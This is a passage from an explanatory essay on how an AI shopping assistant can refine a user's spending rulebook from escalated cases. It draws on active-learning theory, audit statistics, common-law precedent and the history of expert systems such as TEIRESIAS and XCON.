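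In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) adapt the idea by showing people rules that approximate a model's confident decisions and challenging them to produce a counterexample. A plain-language rulebook suits this approach because its rules are already readable. A user who sees "charges that a shop adds at checkout need no approval" may think of a protection plan as a counterexample within seconds, without waiting for 600 audits. Searching for counterexamples can't replace the audits, though, because people choose the cases deliberately, so the share of errors among them doesn't show how often the agent errs in ordinary use.

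### Answers that are sometimes wrong

A single careless answer can make a binary search return the wrong limit. If a user with a limit of $300 says yes to $512 by mistake and then correctly refuses the next nine prices, the assistant concludes that the limit is $512. If the user gets 10% of questions wrong, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The assistant could ask each of the ten questions five times, for a total of 50, and go with the majority answer. At least three of the five answers are right 99.1% of the time, so the chance that all ten majorities are right is about 92%.

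Probabilistic bisection uses the questions more efficiently. Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe how it works for a threshold such as a price limit:

1. The learner gives every possible limit a probability, starting with equal ones.
2. It asks about the price that divides the total probability in half.
3. It raises the probability of the limits that agree with the answer and lowers that of the others. With a 10% error rate, a "yes" to $512 multiplies the probability of the limits it supports by 1.8 and that of the rest by 0.2.
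4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and finally picks the limit in the middle of the remaining probability.

No limit's probability reaches zero, so later answers can make a limit likely again after a careless answer made it unlikely. Castro and Nowak show that a closely related method reduces the error exponentially with the number of questions, though more slowly than a binary search with perfect answers.

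Both remedies require the errors to be independent. If a user takes "$55" to be the price before shipping, they will probably make the same mistake all five times. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from lasting misunderstandings like this and half from slips. Five repeats then raise the chance of a correct search from 35% to only about 59%, and further repeats barely help. Rewording the question or showing the full bill might help more, because it could clear up the misunderstanding.

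Error rates also vary from question to question. A user with a limit of about $300 knows what to say about $10 or $1,000 but may answer almost at random about $301. A binary search quickly moves to the prices where the user is least sure. If the user is right 60% of the time at those prices, the majority of five answers will be right only 68% of the time.

Castro and Nowak describe this with an exponent κ. At a distance z from the limit, the probability of a "yes" differs from one half by an amount proportional to z^(κ−1). If κ = 1, the user is reasonably reliable even right beside the limit, and the error still falls exponentially. If κ = 2, reliability fades steadily as the price approaches the limit, which Castro and Nowak consider the most likely case in practice. The fastest possible decline after n answers is then proportional to

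- 1/n if the learner chooses its questions
- 1/n^(2/3) if it asks about random cases

Ignoring constants, 1,000 answers reduce the error to 0.1% with chosen questions and 1% with random ones. Choosing questions still helps, but far less than with perfect answers, where ten questions were enough to find the right limit among 1,024. When κ = 2, halving the uncertainty about where the limit lies takes roughly four times as many answers, rather than the one extra question it takes with perfect answers.

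*Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) proves that, in commonly studied settings, no strategy for choosing cases has a better convergence rate than random sampling if the noise condition also allows cases where both verdicts are equally good.

The error measure in these results counts a wrong verdict for less when the user was nearly undecided. This makes sense for a $301 grinder, because the user hardly cares either way. It makes less sense when the question is confusing, as with a contract whose renewal terms are hard to follow, because the user might answer almost at random and still care a great deal about the result. Edge cases include both kinds of question, so an agent that escalates at the right moments may still collect the user's least reliable answers and turn them into permanent rules.

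### Rules that the rulebook can't express

Suppose the user will pay up to $50 for their own things and up to $150 for work equipment, because their employer reimburses them for it. The rulebook describes purchases by product, price and shop, but not by who ultimately pays. It starts with a $50 limit.

The user approves a $90 keyboard for the office, and the agent adds a rule that allows keyboards from that shop up to $90. A month later, the agent buys an $85 keyboard for the user's home, and the user objects. The agent adds an exception for that model. The same thing happens with a webcam and then a desk lamp. Adding exceptions for particular models can't solve the problem, because the user may want the same keyboard from the same shop for the office but not for home.

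Suppose 20% of purchases cost between $50 and $150, and 30% of these are for work. The best rule the agent can write is to refuse them all, which is wrong for 6% of all purchases. That is the rule it started with. If the agent turns the first answer about each kind of purchase into a lasting rule, it does worse:

- 30% of its new rules say "buy", and they are wrong 70% of the time.
- 70% of its new rules say "refuse", and they are wrong 30% of the time.

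On average, the new rules are wrong in 42% of the cases they cover, or 8.4% of all purchases. Replacing each rule whenever the user gives a new answer gives the same average. The amendments raised the disagreement rate from 6% to 8.4%, even though every answer was honest and correct.

A more careful agent would notice the conflicting answers and keep asking, but Beygelzimer and colleagues show that it may never be able to stop. If the best rule the agent can express is wrong on a share η of cases, then in the worst case it must ask a number of questions proportional to ηT to learn as much from T cases as if it had seen every answer. With η = 6%, that is on the order of 600 questions in 10,000 purchases. For a simple price limit, the corresponding figure was at most about 18.

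Adding a term to the rulebook for whether the employer pays removes the problem, because the agent then has two ordinary price limits to learn. Recognising that a term is missing is harder, since careless answers and changes of mind also produce contradictions. The pattern of answers offers some clues to the cause. If the user was careless, asking again about the same purchase will often bring a different answer. If the user changed their mind, the new answers should agree with one another. If a term is missing, the user gives the same answer each time to the same purchase, but keeps giving different answers to purchases that look alike to the agent. In that case, asking the user what distinguishes two such purchases is more useful than asking for another verdict.

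*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a milder form of the problem in robots. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot identifies the neglected feature from the demonstrations, offers pairs of movements that differ in that feature, and tells the person what to focus on. In simulation, directing the questions this way improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a study with real users, both the directed questions and the explanations helped. But the method selects from a list of features the robot already has, so it could help with a user who forgot to mention who pays only if the list included that feature.

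Missing features also make it riskier to ask only about the cases that seem most informative. In one set of experiments in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), learners fit straight lines to data from a cubic curve. Learners that gave far more weight to how informative a question seemed than to how representative it was did worse than learners that chose questions at random. A learner with the wrong kind of rule also estimates poorly which questions are informative.

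### Wishes that change

If the user's wishes keep changing, the rulebook can't settle permanently on the right rules, but it may still stay close to them. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) ask how fast a concept can change before a learner loses track of it.

In their model, the learner predicts the verdict on each case and then sees the correct one. From one case to the next, the correct verdict may change on at most a share Δ of all cases. Their algorithm uses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of the last m answers.

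The choice of m is a compromise. With few answers, the learner can't identify the rule well, which causes an error of about d/m, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the candidate rules are. With many answers, the oldest are out of date, which adds an error of about mΔ. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal:

m ≈ √(d/Δ), with an error of about √(dΔ)

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the user's wishes must change at a rate of no more than about ε²/d to keep the error below ε, so halving the error requires them to change four times more slowly. Helmbold and Long prove that, for two common kinds of rule, no algorithm can tolerate change faster than a constant times ε²/d.

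For a price limit, d = 1. Suppose the user's verdict changes on 0.01% of cases from one purchase to the next, which could add up to 10% over 1,000 purchases. The agent does best by using about the last 100 answers, which gives an error of about 1%. An agent that gives equal weight to its last 10,000 answers would rely mostly on wishes the user no longer has.

These figures are for an agent that gets an answer after every purchase. If it gets an answer only once in 50 purchases, the user's wishes change 50 times as much between answers. The agent should then rely on only about the last 14 answers, and its error rises to about 7%. If it stops asking, its rule becomes outdated as the user's wishes change, even if the rule was once exactly right.

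Old answers must therefore expire. The agent could date each amendment and ask the user to confirm it after a certain time or number of uses. But expiry makes rare exceptions harder to remember. If 1 purchase in 200 includes a subscription, the last 100 random answers contain none 61% of the time, so an agent that forgets everything older will often lose what it learned about subscriptions. It may be better to let inferred preferences expire and keep explicit prohibitions until the user withdraws them. That protects the user against forgotten exceptions, but the agent will occasionally refuse needlessly because a prohibition is out of date.

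The mix of purchases can also change, for instance when the user has a child or starts a business. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) extends the analysis to a slowly changing mix of cases and describes an algorithm whose long-run error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

### What a clean audit shows

Suppose the user audits n random decisions and finds no errors. If the agent's error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Any error rate above 3/n would produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

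| Random decisions without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 600 | About 0.5% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the standard warning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero. After 600 decisions with no observed errors, the agent could still be wrong about 1 purchase in 200, and those purchases could be the subscriptions.

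The limit also depends on counting the right cases. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a test of software that checks the work of AI agents. The test included 271 altered programs, and the checker accepted none of the defective ones. An earlier version of the analysis used all 271 to calculate that the checker would accept at most 1.4% of defective programs. But only the 209 defective programs could have revealed such an error, so the correct limit was 1.8%.

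The difference can be much larger for a rare kind of case. If 600 clean decisions include only three subscriptions, the limit for subscriptions is based on those three alone, and at 95% confidence the agent could still be mishandling up to 63% of all subscriptions. Reviewing 60 subscriptions without finding an error would lower this limit to about 5%. However, the user can pick out subscriptions for review only if something other than the agent's own judgment identifies them, such as a list of recurring payments from the bank.

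The user can make mistakes in an audit too. If they notice only 60% of the errors they review, then finding no errors in n decisions gives an upper bound on the true error rate of about 5/n instead of 3/n. For 600 decisions, the upper bound is about 0.8%.

The rule of three also assumes that the user chooses n in advance. Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time, and the user keeps auditing until they see 300 correct decisions in a row. They will get there after about 1,900 audits on average, even if the agent never improves. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a method that puts an upper limit on the probability that the next case will bring a kind of failure testers haven't seen yet. The limit remains valid however often they check the results and whenever they stop. Extensions cover a test sample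 that differs from real use in a known way and failure labels from an imperfect automatic judge.

Even a valid limit applies only to the rulebook and the user's wishes at the time of the audit. If a new amendment causes the agent to get 2% of purchases wrong, an agent whose error limit was 0.5% can then have an error rate of 2% or more. The user can keep the earlier results for purchases that the amendment doesn't affect, but needs a new sample of those it does.

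## Common law as a record of rules built case by case

The learners in the proofs start with a list of candidate rules or a reliable measure of how similar two cases are, but judges usually have neither. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts have developed much of the law of contracts, property and accidents by settling one dispute at a time and treating each decision as a guide to the next.

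### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is an earlier decision that serves as an example or a rule for later ones. Courts generally respect precedents even when the judges would have decided differently. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models, notes that courts have a duty to follow the decisions of higher courts and, with exceptions, their own past decisions.

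Precedents matter most where a rule's wording doesn't settle a case. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) illustrates this with legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars fall within the rule's settled core, but bicycles, pushchairs and an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where a court has to use its own judgement. Once a court has ruled on bicycles, later courts can compare scooters and tricycles with them, and the meaning of "vehicle" gradually becomes more definite.

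A court that faces a precedent can follow it, distinguish it, or, if it has the authority, overrule it. Distinguishing a precedent means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Once a precedent is overruled, it no longer guides anyone.

The shopping assistant has the same options. Its user approved a $46 grinder with $9 shipping. The assistant would follow that precedent if it bought a $44 toaster with $8 shipping without asking, and distinguish it if it stopped to ask about a $10 cable with $45 shipping. It should leave overruling to the user, who might say, "From now on, $50 includes shipping."

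### Precedents as rankings of reasons

A court has to know what a decision settled before it can follow or distinguish it. *Political Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Ponzetto (2010), describes a long-standing view that every case has one ground of decision that lawyers can identify unambiguously. The grinder example makes this hard to believe, since the answer "yes, buy it" fits at least three rules.

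Grant Lamond gave another account in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), in which a precedent is a judgement that certain facts justified the outcome despite everything in the case that weighed against it. Later courts must treat that judgement as correct for those facts, but they may decide differently if new facts change the balance.

John Horty turned the idea into a formal theory, the reason model, in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). It works as follows:

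1. Describe each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one outcome or the other.
2. Record the decision together with its reason, which is one or more of the factors that favoured the winning outcome.
3. Rank that reason above all the opposing factors in the case.
4. In a new case, check whether each possible outcome has some supporting reason that would leave all earlier rankings intact. If only one outcome does, the precedents settle the case. If both do, the case is open.

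In symbols, if the recorded reason is U and the opposing factors are V, the decision establishes V < U. It also establishes V′ < U′ whenever U′ contains U and V′ is part of V, because extra support or weaker opposition can't weaken the winning side's case. A set of decisions is consistent if it never implies both A < B and B < A.

Suppose the assistant tracks two factors in favour of a purchase (the shop takes returns, and the user needs the item this week) and two against (the total exceeds $50, and the seller has no reviews). The user approves the $55 grinder, which is returnable and which the user needs this week because the old one has broken. Later, the user asks for a desk lamp that costs $58 in total and is returnable but not urgent.

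| Reason recorded for the grinder | Ranking | What happens with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The shop takes returns | Returns outrank a total over $50 | The assistant buys it without asking |
| The shop takes returns and the user needs it this week | The two together outrank a total over $50 | The case is open, so the assistant asks |

The shorter reason sets a wider precedent because a later purchase needs fewer factors to match it. Even under that precedent, the user could refuse a returnable $60 kettle because its seller has no reviews. This wouldn't contradict the approval of the grinder, where that factor was absent, so the assistant should ask about the kettle whichever reason it recorded.

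The order of the cases also matters. Suppose the user would approve the grinder, saying "I can always send it back", but would refuse the lamp because it is too expensive for something they don't need yet. If the grinder comes first, the assistant records the option to return it as the reason for approval and then buys the lamp, a silent error.

If the lamp comes first, the refusal establishes that a total over $50 outweighs being able to return the item. The grinder is then an open case because no earlier decision involved urgency, so the assistant asks the user about it. When the user says that they can always send it back, the assistant can't record that as the whole reason without contradicting the lamp decision. It has to ask what makes the grinder different, and so it learns about the urgency. The user wants the same things in either order, but the assistant makes a mistake only when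 the grinder comes first.

If the user replies only "yes, buy it", the assistant has no stated reason to record. The cautious choice is to record every factor that favoured the purchase, so that the precedent covers only cases where the argument for buying is at least as strong as in the original.

Horty also proved that respecting the rankings is equivalent to keeping each earlier rule and adding an exception whenever a court distinguishes it. An agent could therefore store its user's decisions as rules with exceptions, provided it checks each new exception against all earlier cases.

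The check guarantees consistency but not agreement with the intended rule. If the first decision was careless, the assistant will extend the mistake to later cases. The basic model also treats each factor as either present or absent. "Over $50" applies equally to a $58 lamp and a $900 laptop, so the wider precedent would let the assistant buy the laptop as long as the shop takes returns.

### What happens when biased judges add distinctions

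Economists have asked whether a long series of such decisions improves the law. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, assume that appellate judges have their own policy preferences and can, with some effort, distinguish precedents but can't overrule them. A judge who dislikes a precedent therefore brings in a fact that the earlier court ignored. The judge's reasons may be selfish, but the law now reflects more information.

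Suppose a dog bites someone, and a court scores the dog's aggressiveness and the owner's carelessness from 0 to 100, with every combination equally common. Ideally, the owner should pay if the two scores add up to more than 100. The first judge, who is sympathetic to owners, looks only at aggressiveness and makes them pay only if the dog scores above 67. This rule gives the wrong result in about 28% of cases. A neutral judge who used aggressiveness alone would set the line at 50 and still be wrong in 25%.

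A second judge must keep the line between calmer and fiercer dogs at 67 but can add carelessness to the rule. Under the best version of the new rule, owners of calmer dogs pay if their carelessness exceeds 67, and owners of fiercer dogs pay if it exceeds 17. This lowers the error to about 14%. If the second judge also favours owners and sets the carelessness limits at 78 and 22, the error is still only about 15%, so considering carelessness reduces error far more than the judge's bias increases it.

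Gennaioli and Shleifer call their general result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo. According to the theorem, the law improves on average as judges distinguish earlier cases, even if the judges are biased. The law won't necessarily become fully efficient, which in these models means producing the best overall balance of costs and benefits.

A shopping assistant's rulebook becomes more precise when an amendment adds a relevant fact, such as whether an employer will pay. The assistant can't count on the other source of improvement, which is biases cancelling out. That happens only when different judges lean in different directions, and a user who underestimates the cost of subscriptions will do so in every answer.

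*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), a companion paper by the same economists, considers judges who replace earlier rules outright. It finds that the law then becomes unstable and rarely converges to efficiency, because each new rule discards what the old one had captured. This suggests that when a user's new answer seems to contradict an existing rule, an agent should add a condition to the rule rather than replace it, unless the user has changed their mind.

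### When a rational court stops learning

Baker and Mezzetti (2010), in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, leave out the biases and consider only the cost of a decision. Their model closely resembles the search for a price limit. A single court that lasts forever wants to permit activities below an unknown threshold and forbid those above it. Cases arrive at random. The court can investigate a case at cost C and learn for certain which side of the threshold it falls on, or it can decide at no cost by comparing the case with precedents, at the risk of an error that costs L. Baker and Mezzetti also mention applying the model to a frontline employee deciding which grievances to send up the chain of command, much like an agent deciding when to escalate.

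Suppose the assistant knows that its user's spending limit is between $200 and $600, with every amount equally likely. An interruption costs the user $1 and a wrong decision costs $4. For a $250 purchase, there is a one in eight chance that the limit is lower, so buying without asking has an expected cost of 50 cents. At $300, the expected cost reaches $1, the same as the cost of asking. If the assistant considers only the current purchase, it will buy at prices up to $300, refuse at $500 and above, and ask in between. An assistant that also values what it will learn for later purchases should ask about a wider range of prices.

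This court always decides some uncertain cases without investigating, however little effort a question takes. Close to a known precedent, the chance of an error is so small that even an easy question isn't worth the effort. The cautious learners in the earlier proofs would ask in all these cases, but Baker and Mezzetti's court accepts occasional silent errors because it takes the effort of asking into account.

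The long-run outcome depends on whether C is more or less than L/2. A guess in the middle of the uncertain range is wrong half the time, so its average loss is L/2.

- If C is at most L/2, a question about the hardest cases is always worth its cost, and the court eventually learns the exact threshold.
- If C is more than L/2, a question is worthwhile only for its value in later cases. That value shrinks as the uncertain range narrows, so at some point the court stops investigating for good.

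When cases and thresholds are spread evenly over a range of length 1, the court stops once the width of the uncertain part falls to

4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL)

where δ is the weight it gives to the next case relative to the present one. If prices run from $0 to $1,000, and an interruption and a mistake each cost $1, an assistant with δ = 0.99 stops asking when about $40 of uncertainty remains. With δ = 0.9, it stops at about $444. If it then sets the limit in the middle of that range, it will on average decide 11% of purchases wrongly, and it will never correct them. The rulebook converges in the sense that it stops changing, but it doesn't converge on the intended rule.

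American courts have searched for a numerical threshold in much the same way. Baker and Mezzetti cite a series of Supreme Court cases on punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The Court found a ratio of 4 to 1 between punitive and compensatory damages acceptable in 1991, and in 1993 it indicated that 10 to 1 would also be acceptable. It rejected 500 to 1 in 1996 and 145 to 1 in 2003. These rulings by themselves did not settle whether ratios between 10 to 1 and 145 to 1 were acceptable.

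The model also implies that a court should sometimes treat identical cases differently. Suppose the assistant refuses a $510 purchase without asking, because the price is above $500. The user then approves one at $490, so the limit must be between $490 and $600. By the same calculation as before, the assistant should now buy at prices up to about $517, which includes the purchase it refused earlier. The assistant is correcting its guess about the user's wishes, which haven't changed, though an observer might mistake this for drift. In the published version of the paper, Baker and Mezzetti (2012) add that such inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns.

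This correction is possible because the court moves its boundaries only after investigating a case and never treats its guesses, made by comparison, as precedents. If the assistant had stored its own refusal at $510 as evidence of the user's wishes, its upper boundary would have stayed too low even after the new answer. An agent loses this protection if it saves its unconfirmed decisions to memory and later treats them as examples.

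Baker and Mezzetti, whose conclusions assume that investigations reveal the truth, suggest that judicial mistakes would cancel out over time if the average decision were informative. A user's mistakes would not cancel out if they came from repeating the same misunderstanding.

### Courts that seemed to agree, then didn't

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested whether real law settles down by studying one rule, the economic loss rule. This rule limits lawsuits in tort, the part of law that covers wrongful harm outside contracts. If a builder fits leaky windows, the homeowner must rely on a contract and can't sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, because the loss is purely financial. If the rain also ruins the furniture, the homeowner can sue in tort.

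The researchers collected all 461 state appellate decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005 that applied the rule to a construction dispute. They chose construction because the industry is similar across the United States and its technology changed little in those years, so a good rule in one state or decade should also have been good in another. They read each opinion and recorded the court's main exception to the rule, if any. Counting exceptions rather than victories avoids the problem that parties tend to settle easy cases and litigate uncertain ones.

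The researchers sorted the exceptions into two groups. Most states accept the "generally recognised" ones, such as fraud and damage to other property. Some courts accept the "idiosyncratic" ones and others reject them. Colorado courts, for example, let homeowners sue builders in tort for financial losses, but Utah courts don't. For each idiosyncratic decision, the researchers knew of a case with similar facts in which a court had applied the rule.

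| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 290 | 63% |
| Generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Niblett and colleagues tested two plausible candidates for the best rule. If the best rule has no exceptions, courts should make fewer exceptions of any kind over time. If the best rule includes the generally recognised exceptions, idiosyncratic exceptions should disappear.

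For about twenty years the law seemed to be converging. Exceptions became rarer through the 1970s and 1980s, and by the mid-1990s courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in only about 10% of cases. Both trends then reversed, and in the last decade of the sample idiosyncratic exceptions grew as a share of all cases and of all exceptions. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged.

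The search missed many construction cases from the 1970s and 1980s because they don't mention the economic loss rule by name. Plaintiffs probably did better in those cases, so the sample may understate early exceptions. That wouldn't readily explain the rise after the mid-1990s.

Plaintiffs tried other kinds of claims when courts rejected one, and this change accounts for some of the increase in exceptions. Niblett and colleagues also found that the law was influenced by the parties' relative economic power and by federal decisions that didn't bind the state courts. A shopping assistant could face a similar problem if shops redesign their checkouts once assistants start to refuse a certain kind of charge, because rules that fit the old charges perfectly could fail on the new ones.

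The study covers one disputed doctrine on the border between two fields of law, and Niblett and colleagues expect faster agreement on less controversial rules. It also combines decisions from many state court systems, each with the final say over its own law. A user's rulebook has only one authority, so the differences between Colorado and Utah have no direct counterpart. But courts also changed course within a single state. In 1999, Florida's highest court allowed a home buyer to sue an engineer for negligently failing to find defects, contrary to earlier Florida decisions. The study is therefore good evidence that a rule can remain unsettled after a long decline in exceptions, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen with a single person's rules.

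### Does the case at hand distort the rule?

Common law judges make rules while deciding real disputes, which lawyers have traditionally regarded as a strength. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that it may be a weakness. A rule covers many future cases, but the judge sees only one, and the rule will be worse if that one is unusual. The problem can arise in any case, not only famous or difficult ones, because a dispute that a judge has to resolve commands attention. Schauer argues that its vividness makes the court think it is more typical than it is.

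Narrow rulings don't entirely avoid the problem. As Schauer points out, a reason is always more general than the case it explains, so a judge who gives a reason has also said something about other cases. When the user says "I can always send it back" about a $55 grinder, nothing prompts them to think of a mattress that is returnable in theory but almost impossible to get back into its box.

The distortion Schauer describes occurs in the mind of the person who answers, and it can happen even if the agent picks the case at random. This differs from sampling bias, in which the cases the agent asks about are unrepresentative.

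In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), one of two replies published alongside Schauer's article, Sherwin finds the warning about cognitive biases very persuasive but suggests that the overall verdict may be too severe, at least for more traditional common law. Traditional judges compare the dispute with a series of earlier ones before they state a rule. A user who answers a pop-up question, however, sees only the present case unless the agent supplies others.

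Rachlinski (2006) compares two ways of making law. Courts build it from the bottom up, one dispute at a time, while legislatures build it from the top down, starting with general principles. The assistant's original $50 limit was a top-down rule, written with no particular case in view, and it didn't mention shipping. People can give too much weight to the case in front of them, but that case can also reveal a question that the rule's author missed.

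The assistant can combine these advantages by taking the question from the case and then showing the user other cases before writing the amendment. After the user approves the grinder, the assistant could ask whether the same answer would hold for a $10 item with $45 shipping, or for a monthly protection plan. This takes more of the user's time, so it makes most sense for amendments that would cover many purchases or expensive ones.

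### Precedents for AI systems

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of several proposals for guiding AI with decided cases, describes how to build a collection of cases before a system faces them. The researchers demonstrated the process with requests for legal advice, starting from 33 questions, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified the facts that should affect a chatbot's answer. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, these included whether children played the games and what data the company collected. GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one fact at a time. Under the proposal, members of the public would judge which answers were appropriate for each variation.

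Such variations could serve as the comparison cases that Schauer's judge lacks. In a 2024 paper, Caputo suggests a similar method for general principles, in which a model would generate examples of how a principle might apply and people would mark the ones that match what they mean. Caputo cautions that language models tend to produce typical examples, while the doubtful cases lie at the edges of a word's meaning. The proposal still lacked an empirical test.

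The two papers by Caputo draw on legal theorists who disagree about the role of past cases. Hart treated rules as central and cases as a way to fill in their meaning. Cass Sunstein argued that courts mainly reason from one case to another, and that people can agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right. An agent built on Sunstein's view would keep a file of decided cases and write few general rules. This would avoid recording reasons the user never gave, but the agent would have to judge which old case each new one resembles.

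In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a method of this kind, which they first described in 2023. For each new case, a program retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or not applicable, and the decisions in the precedents determine the result. In the comparison condition, people and models decided cases using written guidelines.

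The experiment covered five groups. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. For two groups defined by their experience of online abuse, 60 crowd workers rated the toxicity of posts on a five-point scale. Chen and Zhang measured accuracy against the groups' recorded decisions and ratings. In four of the five groups, precedents raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and by 21 to 33 points when language models did. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, the gains of 3 and 11 points were too uncertain to count as improvements. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts left less for precedents to clarify.

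The improvement depended on making the precedents binding. After choosing precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow those precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. In the fifth group, where binding precedents had not helped, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Most participants seem to have been better at recognising a similar case than at deciding a new one. An assistant could use this by asking, "Is this more like the grinder or the lamp?"

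The results may not carry over to an agent's escalations. The participants were trying to match a group's standards, whereas a user knows their own wishes directly and may gain less from seeing old cases. The precedents were also a random sample of past decisions, and none were added during the experiment. An agent that learns from escalations would have mostly hard cases on file, and an early mistake could affect which later cases it asks about. Chen and Zhang treated past decisions as reliable, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when some of those decisions are careless.

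Accuracy also depended on how many cases the program retrieved. In simulations with fewer retrieved cases, accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three. It levelled off at about three cases in one group but was still rising at ten in another. A new user's agent would have only a few decisions to draw on, so its accuracy would be unpredictable.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo extends the comparison to training AI models. Past decisions constrain a judge much as training data constrains a model, and in both cases several new rulings or outputs may fit the past equally well. Judges then turn to principles such as fairness, and developers try to instil similar principles in models. The essay makes a good case that the two fields share a problem, but it argues by analogy, and the analogy is weakest where one person supplies all the decisions.

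### One user instead of a court

In court, each side searches for helpful precedents and explains why the other side's don't apply, so the judge usually learns the most important differences between the new case and the old ones. A shopping assistant, by contrast, chooses the facts, frames the question and writes the amendment itself, and the user may spend only a few seconds on the answer. If the assistant omits that a protection plan renews every month, nobody else in the conversation has a reason to mention it.

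The losing side in a case has a strong incentive to appeal to a higher court, which can correct mistakes. In 1977, the economists Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that people challenge inefficient rules in court more often because they have more to gain from changing them, so the law could improve even if judges weren't trying to improve it. This depends on someone noticing the harm. When an assistant overpays for shipping by $6, the shop has no reason to complain and the user may never look at the receipt.

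Disagreements among appellate judges also show where the law is uncertain, a signal that is missing when a single user answers. In the study by Niblett and colleagues, at least one judge dissented in 19% of the decisions that relied on an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that relied on a generally recognised one.

Baker and Mezzetti point out that a court sees a biased selection of cases if one side finds it easier to bring them, and they conjecture that the court should then rely less on precedents that favour that side. Sellers put far more effort into getting purchases in front of an assistant than anyone puts into preventing them. An assistant that sees many tempting offers will collect many approvals, so it should be slower to extend an approval to a new kind of purchase than to extend a refusal.

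A user can clarify or change a rule more easily than a judge can. Judges have to infer what a legislature or an earlier court meant, and they hesitate to overrule because people have relied on the old rule. The user is the authority on what they want, can explain an earlier answer, and can withdraw it without upsetting anyone else's plans. The agent can make this easier by storing the original case and the user's exact words with each amendment, so the user can see what prompted a rule before deciding whether to keep it.

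## Expert systems corrected one case at a time

An agent that stores the original case with each amendment would follow a practice some builders of expert systems adopted in the 1980s. They needed rules that matched the judgement of a specialist, such as a doctor, who could decide individual cases easily but couldn't list everything those decisions depended on.

A "knowledge engineer" usually interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes the resulting "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck": experts were often too busy or unwilling to help, or couldn't put what they knew into words. The University of Texas' *Interaction with Expert* gives the example of a program diagnosing a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headache and heart symptoms. It ranks lung cancer above endocarditis, the heart infection she has. A physician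 sees the mistake at once, because lung cancer fits the symptoms but no doctor would expect it in someone so young. The wrong diagnosis revealed that the program had no rule about age.

### Tracing a mistake to a rule

Davis, in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1977), describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts make such repairs through a dialogue in simplified English. It worked with MYCIN, an expert system that identified the bacteria behind an infection. MYCIN reached its conclusions through chains of rules, so a wrong answer could come from a faulty rule several steps earlier. A repair went roughly as follows:

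1. The expert pointed out a conclusion that was wrong or missing.
2. TEIRESIAS worked backwards. For a wrong conclusion, it showed the rules that had produced it. For a missing one, it showed the rules that could have produced it and explained why they had not applied.
3. The expert corrected a faulty rule or, if the existing rules were sound, stated a new one.
4. TEIRESIAS checked that the change would repair the mistake.

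*Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) follows one session from a misidentified organism to the new rule that corrected the error. TEIRESIAS could use the mistake to check the expert's rule, because a rule that left the conclusion unchanged couldn't be the right repair.

If the shopping assistant paid $45 to ship a $10 cable, the same procedure would lead the user back to the amendment that says shipping doesn't count toward the $50 limit. The user could then correct that amendment instead of adding another rule. But the procedure starts only after someone notices the mistake, and a repair that works for one case can cause mistakes in others.

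### Rulebooks that people never finished

From January 1980, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation regularly used an expert system called R1, later renamed XCON, to check customers' orders. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that the program worked out which parts an order lacked and drew diagrams showing how the computer's roughly 90 components fitted together.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives its accuracy as 95% to 98% and says it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. But the rules became increasingly hard to change, and Digital developed a new rule language for writing a successor.

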